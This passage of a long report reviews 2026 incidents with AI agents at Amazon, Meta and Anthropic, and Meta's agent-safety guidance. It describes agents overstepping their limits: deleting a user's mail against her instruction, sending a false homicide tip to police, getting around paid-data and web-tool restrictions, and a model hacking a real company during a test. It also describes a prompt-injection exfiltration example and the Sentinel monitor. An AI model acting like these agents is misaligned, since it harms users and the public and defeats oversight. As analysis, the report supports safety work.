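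News reports disagree about the dates. Amazon and the Financial Times's sources both place the Cost Explorer interruption in December, so Engadget was wrong in March 2026 to place it "earlier this year". The Financial Times also reported a second incident. Reuters wrote that the newspaper had put both outages in December, and Futurism dated at least two to "last year", but GeekWire and The Decoder, summarizing the same report, put the second only in "recent months". "Recent months" is the safer date for the second incident, since the more exact ones may come from reading December into a sentence that didn't specify it.

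Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. The company was disputing only which part of the business had the incident.

Amazon's retail business later had problems too, with its leaders acknowledging at a meeting in March that "gen-AI assisted changes" were disrupting the online store, according to Futurism. They said such changes would get more oversight. Amazon described the review as "part of normal business" in a Financial Times article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. More than half a dozen Amazon employees told the Guardian that a haphazard push to use AI had led to glaring errors and sloppy code. These reports are weaker evidence about agents, because an "assisted" change may be one that a person wrote with AI help, checked and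 submitted.

Amazon's record shows that this kind of accident wasn't unique to Meta, but it can't show whether Meta had more than its share. That comparison would require knowing how many agents each company has, how much work they do and how many incidents they cause, and the public accounts of these incidents include none of those figures.

### Anthropic's disclosure in October

On 9 October 2026, a third company, Anthropic, published an account of unwanted actions by its own agents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* covers four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access key, and using link-shortening services to escape the limits of a web tool.

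The false police tip is the closest match to the incidents at Meta. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a homicide to a police website and left the fields for a name and contact details blank. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The agents in the Claude incidents were assigned to find material online, according to Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026). So here too, an agent assigned to gather information sent something to strangers. As in March, the danger was that someone, in this case a homicide investigator, might act on a false text.

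Anthropic considers all four kinds of behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it reported in July and September. Those incidents were closer to Meta's own in August, when a model exploited a vulnerability after an outside testing company accidentally gave it internet access (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic published its account itself and presented it as part of an effort to report on model behaviour more often. It briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. Meta confirmed its March incident only after a reporter had seen the internal documents. It is not publicly known whether Meta told any of the users whose data was exposed.

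Сизов reports that Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents, and conceded that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. IANS describes a milder restriction on "some types of internet access", but Сизов quotes the company's wording and is probably right. Meta has announced no comparable step since March.

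Anthropic's disclosure was limited and not especially quick. Anthropic left out the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so it gave less detail about each case. "Minimal real-world impact" is Anthropic's own assessment and deserves the same caution as Meta's "no user data was mishandled". The review that found the problems began in July, but CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the police heard about the tip on 7 October, two days before the report came out.

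The comparison is also slightly unfair to Meta. Claude's actions reached outside organisations that could have gone public, and the Philadelphia police did issue a statement. Meta's exposure stayed inside the company, so Meta had less pressure to explain it. Describing an access-control flaw in detail could also help an attacker.

Anthropic handled that last problem by describing the behaviour and withholding the names. Even while defending itself against a story, Amazon identified the affected service, the kind of error and one new safeguard within about a day. Without naming any systems, Meta could have disclosed the kind of change the employee made, how many people gained access and whether the logs showed that anyone used that access.

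## How Meta used and governed agents before and after

Meta has disclosed little about the agents its staff use, and slightly less about the March exposure. Its public advice on building agents safely is much more detailed. The main document dates from October 2025, before both episodes.

### Staff agents in early 2026

The best-documented staff agent from this period is the in-house tool in the March incident, though few details about it are public. It could evidently read a colleague's question and post to the forum, but it is not publicly known whether it could also read source code, query databases or change live systems, or how many employees had access to it.

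Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed the agent had posted without an employee's approval, a detail Meta had left out of its statement to The Verge.

The Information reported in early 2026 that Meta had officially tied employees' performance to their AI use, and described the company as one of the biggest to force AI use rather than encourage it.

Meta had 78,865 employees at the end of December. If one in ten gave an agent a single task each day, agents would handle almost 8,000 tasks a day. If they made one serious mistake per 1,000 tasks, that would be about eight a day. These rates are invented, but Meta would need to plan for mistakes at that scale.

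The performance policy's effect probably depends on what Meta measures. If Meta counts how often employees run an agent, it rewards use whether or not anyone checks the output, and it could tempt employees to give the agent questions they would otherwise have answered themselves. Measuring finished work would distort behaviour less. No report links the engineer's use of the agent in March to the policy.

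At least one Meta executive was less keen on OpenClaw. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a February Wired story in which he recalls warning his team that they could lose their jobs for running it on their usual work laptops. The headline attributes the restriction to Meta as a whole, but the quoted passage describes only one executive's warning to his team. Yue ran her agent on a Mac mini, so she would probably have complied with such an order had it applied to her.

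Banning OpenClaw while building something similar is a reasonable policy. A company can inspect its own tool, log what it does and limit its access, which is hard to do with software that each employee sets up at home. But the ban protects the company's files and accounts only from outside agents, and doesn't prevent bad advice from an agent the company has approved.

### The purchase of Moltbook

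According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026), Meta announced on 10 March that it had agreed to buy Moltbook. Moltbook's founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division where Yue works. Meta did not disclose the price.

Schlicht had built the site in a weekend by vibe coding, or describing the software to an AI model and letting it write the code. Techzine reports that the site's agents communicated through OpenClaw and that it had nearly 19,000 discussion groups by the time of the sale. The site was insecure enough for people to pose as bots, so people may have written some of the threads that alarmed the public, such as one about an anti-human manifesto.

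Meta's stated interest in Moltbook was in how agents find each other. Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who praised the founders' "approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory" and looked forward to "innovative, secure agentic experiences". Such a directory could let one person's agent look up another's, check whom it represents and arrange a meeting with it. The word "secure" doesn't fit Moltbook's record, but Meta was free to rebuild the site and may have mainly wanted the founders.

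The announcement came in the same week as the data exposure, which seems to be a coincidence. Nobody has reported that Moltbook's software was involved in the exposure, and Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* (2026) gives 16 March as the founders' first day at Meta, just after the week of the exposure.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October 2025, is advice for developers on limiting the damage from prompt injection. Meta calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness" in language models. Until developers can reliably detect it, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session:

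- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs, such as emails from strangers.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

When a job needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person must approve its actions or another reliable check must validate them. A developer can also split the job by starting a new session with an empty context window.

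Meta took the idea partly from a similar rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and partly from Willison's "lethal trifecta". Meta reasons that the worst attacks need A, B and C in sequence. In its hypothetical example, a spam email contains a hidden instruction to send the user's private mail to the attacker. An inbox assistant called Email-Bot reads the instruction (A), gathers the mail (B) and sends it (C).

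Removing any one of the three stops the attack. The developer could let Email-Bot read messages only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no real mail, or have a person check each draft before it goes out. The rule's main strength is that none of these measures relies on the model to recognise the attack.

Another of Meta's examples, a hypothetical "High-Velocity Internal Coder", is closer to the March case. It writes and runs code across a company's own infrastructure and can reach and change some production systems, so it has B and C. Developers want it to work at scale with few human checks, so Meta would remove A by filtering what the agent reads by author. Meta evidently considered it acceptable, at least as far as prompt injection was concerned, for an agent to change live systems with little supervision if its inputs came from trusted authors.

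### The rule applied to February and March

| Property | Yue's agent | The March agent |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy inputs | Yes, since anyone can send an email | Probably not, if it read only a colleague's question and other internal text |
| B: sensitive systems or private data | Yes, her personal mail | Undisclosed |
| C: changing things or communicating externally | Yes, it could trash and archive mail | Probably, since it posted on a forum |

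Yue's agent had all three properties, so Meta's rule required supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". She asked the agent to wait for her, but only in a chat message, and an instruction that the software doesn't enforce is hardly a reliable means of validation.

The rule also suggests when her set-up became risky. An agent with access only to the toy inbox had roughly A and C, because that inbox held nothing important. Connecting a real account added B, so under the rule the agent needed an enforced approval step from then on, however well it had behaved before. This may have happened before she added her personal inbox, because the agent was already archiving mail in her other accounts.

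Meta presents the three ways of complying as alternatives, which they are against prompt injection, but they are not equally good against an agent's own mistakes. Removing the agent's ability to delete would have saved Yue's emails, while restricting it to trusted senders would still have let it trash every message from her friends.

Starting a fresh context window is another measure that protects against attackers but not necessarily against mistakes, because it removes the user's instructions along with any hostile text the agent has read. If Yue's explanation is right, compaction removed her request in much the same way. Restarting the agent halfway through the inbox would also have lost the request unless she had repeated it or saved it in a permanent file.

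The March agent is harder to classify. A Meta employee's question would presumably count as trusted under the filter in the Internal Coder example. But if the agent searched the public web before answering, it also had A. Posting on an internal forum changes something, even if "externally" covers only communication outside the company.

If the agent read only internal text, it had at most properties B and C, and the rule would have allowed it to post without asking anyone. If it had all three, someone should have been supervising it, and Meta would have ignored its own advice. Meta hasn't said whether it applied the rule to its staff tools.

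Neither episode can fairly be called a failure of the rule. Nobody has reported prompt injection in either case, and Meta warned that the rule was not enough to deal with "agent mistakes, hallucinations, excessive privileges". Yue's agent made a mistake with a privilege it didn't need. The March agent gave a wrong answer, which could have been a hallucination (a confident statement the model has made up). Meta's document also recommends the older principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its job requires.

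The document lists misinformation in an agent's response as one of the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, a judgement by Meta that looks worse after March. It is usually correct, since most wrong answers waste a few minutes, but the consequences depend on what the reader can do. The reader in March could change who had access to user data. The rule is based on the agent's own powers and doesn't account for those of the people who follow its advice.

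### Security hires and the August test

Since March, Meta has not publicly described any change to the in-house tool, its permission to post, or the guidance it gives staff about agents. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported on 25 June that Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of the AI security company Virtue AI, were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs with other members of their team. The article linked the hires to Meta's efforts to secure its agents and to wider safety worries about Anthropic's latest models, but did not mention the March exposure.

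In August, news emerged that Muse Spark 1.1, one of Meta's models, had broken into a real company's systems during a "capture the flag" exercise run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. In such an exercise, a model shows its hacking skill by breaking into a practice target. Irregular had set up the test environment wrongly, so the model could reach the internet. A person familiar with the matter told The Information that the model also made changes to the company's systems.

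Meta learned of this when Irregular notified it, according to a company statement quoted in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026). In the same statement, Meta promised a "full retrospective once we have all the facts". Four months later, no such report appears to be public. A good one would cover much of what Blunt Rochester asked for in her letter, including a time-stamped account of the incident and the complete instructions given to the model.

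The case has limited bearing on workplace agents. The model attacked a computer during a test designed to find out how well it could do so, whereas staff agents get ordinary tasks, such as answering a forum question. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) points out that the incidents at all three companies occurred in evaluations, not in customer deployments. Testers may also weaken a model's usual safeguards to see what it can do, and Blunt Rochester asked whether this test's design had encouraged the attack.

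Irregular's case is partly similar to Yue's. Irregular meant to keep the model off the internet, and Yue meant to keep her agent from deleting anything, but in both cases the software allowed what they had ruled out. Javvad Malik, a security adviser at the training company KnowBe4, warned Maundrill's readers against assuming that the model had decided by itself to become a criminal, since people had given it internet access, tools and an objective. A company can check what access an agent actually has before it starts, without predicting what the model will do with it.

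Monitoring is the other common problem. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that the AI companies were not watching their models in real time. Yue was able to stop her agent because she saw its commands appearing in her chat, but a company with thousands of agents can't rely on someone happening to look.

Blunt Rochester also asked how the safety controls on models used inside Meta differ from those on public versions. This is probably her most relevant question for staff agents, because an in-house tool could be running on a model with weaker controls than customers get. Any difference may not have mattered in March, though, because controls that make a model refuse dangerous requests would do little to prevent a mistaken answer to a technical question.

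### Muse and the Sentinel

On 8 September, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for the general public, initially in the United States. It connects to a user's email, calendar, messages and other accounts, so it can do much of what OpenClaw does. The main practical difference is that Muse runs on a virtual machine (a software-made computer reserved for one user) in Meta's cloud, where Meta sets up the safeguards.

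An agent that reads email from strangers, holds private data and can send messages has all three properties in the Rule of Two, so it needs supervision. Meta wrote in 2025 that it would research "oversight agents" to take over some approvals from people. Muse has a similar component called the Sentinel. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the Sentinel runs on the same machine as Muse but is separated from it at the system level, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval.

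Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that when Muse proposes an action, the Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user. Users can give Muse read-only access to a service and can limit a permission to a particular task, transaction or period. Meta also promises a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

This addresses Yue's problem fairly directly. With read-only access to her mailbox, Muse could have listed its suggestions but not acted on them. The record would have given her a full list of deleted messages. She has never published such a list for the February episode and may not have had one. Axios cited her case in its launch article as an example of the danger, though it says the agent deleted files from her Mac, when it deleted emails.

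It is less clear how well Muse would protect a user who left the settings alone. Meta's examples of sensitive actions that need approval include sending an email and making a purchase, but not deleting or archiving an email. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action start to approve without thinking, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them. This is a sensible compromise, but the user's protection depends on which tasks count as lower-risk. If Muse assessed each action separately, it might archive 3,000 messages without asking for approval, because archiving a single newsletter is trivial.

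Meta was much more open about Muse than about its staff tool. Alongside the launch it published a long technical article, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), with the stated aim of giving readers a sense of "how — and how much — you can trust it in practice". A company has more reason to explain a product it wants strangers to connect to their email than an internal tool, even one that could affect those same people's data.

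In *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, Koebler (2026) reported, based on internal posts and a Meta source, that engineers had found several flaws in the software that separates each user's agent from Meta's own systems. At least one could have given an ordinary user access to sensitive internal databases. Repairs began on 27 August, 12 days before Muse launched, and continued afterwards. The source complained of "half-baked protections", while a Meta spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse secure.

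Later in September, Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) reported another flaw, which could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. An outside researcher had found it through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting security problems, and Meta strengthened its safety warning to users. These flaws differ from the February and March episodes because they were weaknesses that a person could have exploited, and neither report describes an agent exceeding its task. As in March, however, the danger was that people would reach data they had no right to see.

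Mishaps involving the agent's own behaviour followed in November. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) cites internal posts in which Meta employees said Muse had gone into encrypted personal messages, made up information about purchases, and sent users chats that seemed to be meant for other people. Some employees worried that it was mixing up accounts and exposing private data. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Muse posted bank balances, and that Meta called the mishaps isolated incidents.

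The Sentinel is better suited to some of these failures than others. It is meant to stop actions such as posting a bank balance, so that failure is the most worrying if the posts are accurate. Users may have already given Muse permission to read messages in an account they connected, even if they never expected it to look there. A made-up purchase is a false statement, like the wrong answer in March, and a system that checks permissions has no particular way of catching it. Chats that reach the wrong person could come from an ordinary software fault that doesn't involve the model.

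Muse had more than 10 million downloads by mid-November, so some mishaps were almost inevitable. A collection of employees' posts can't show how common they are. Meta could support its description of the mishaps as isolated by publishing how many users reported an action they hadn't authorised, and how many of those actions the Sentinel had approved.
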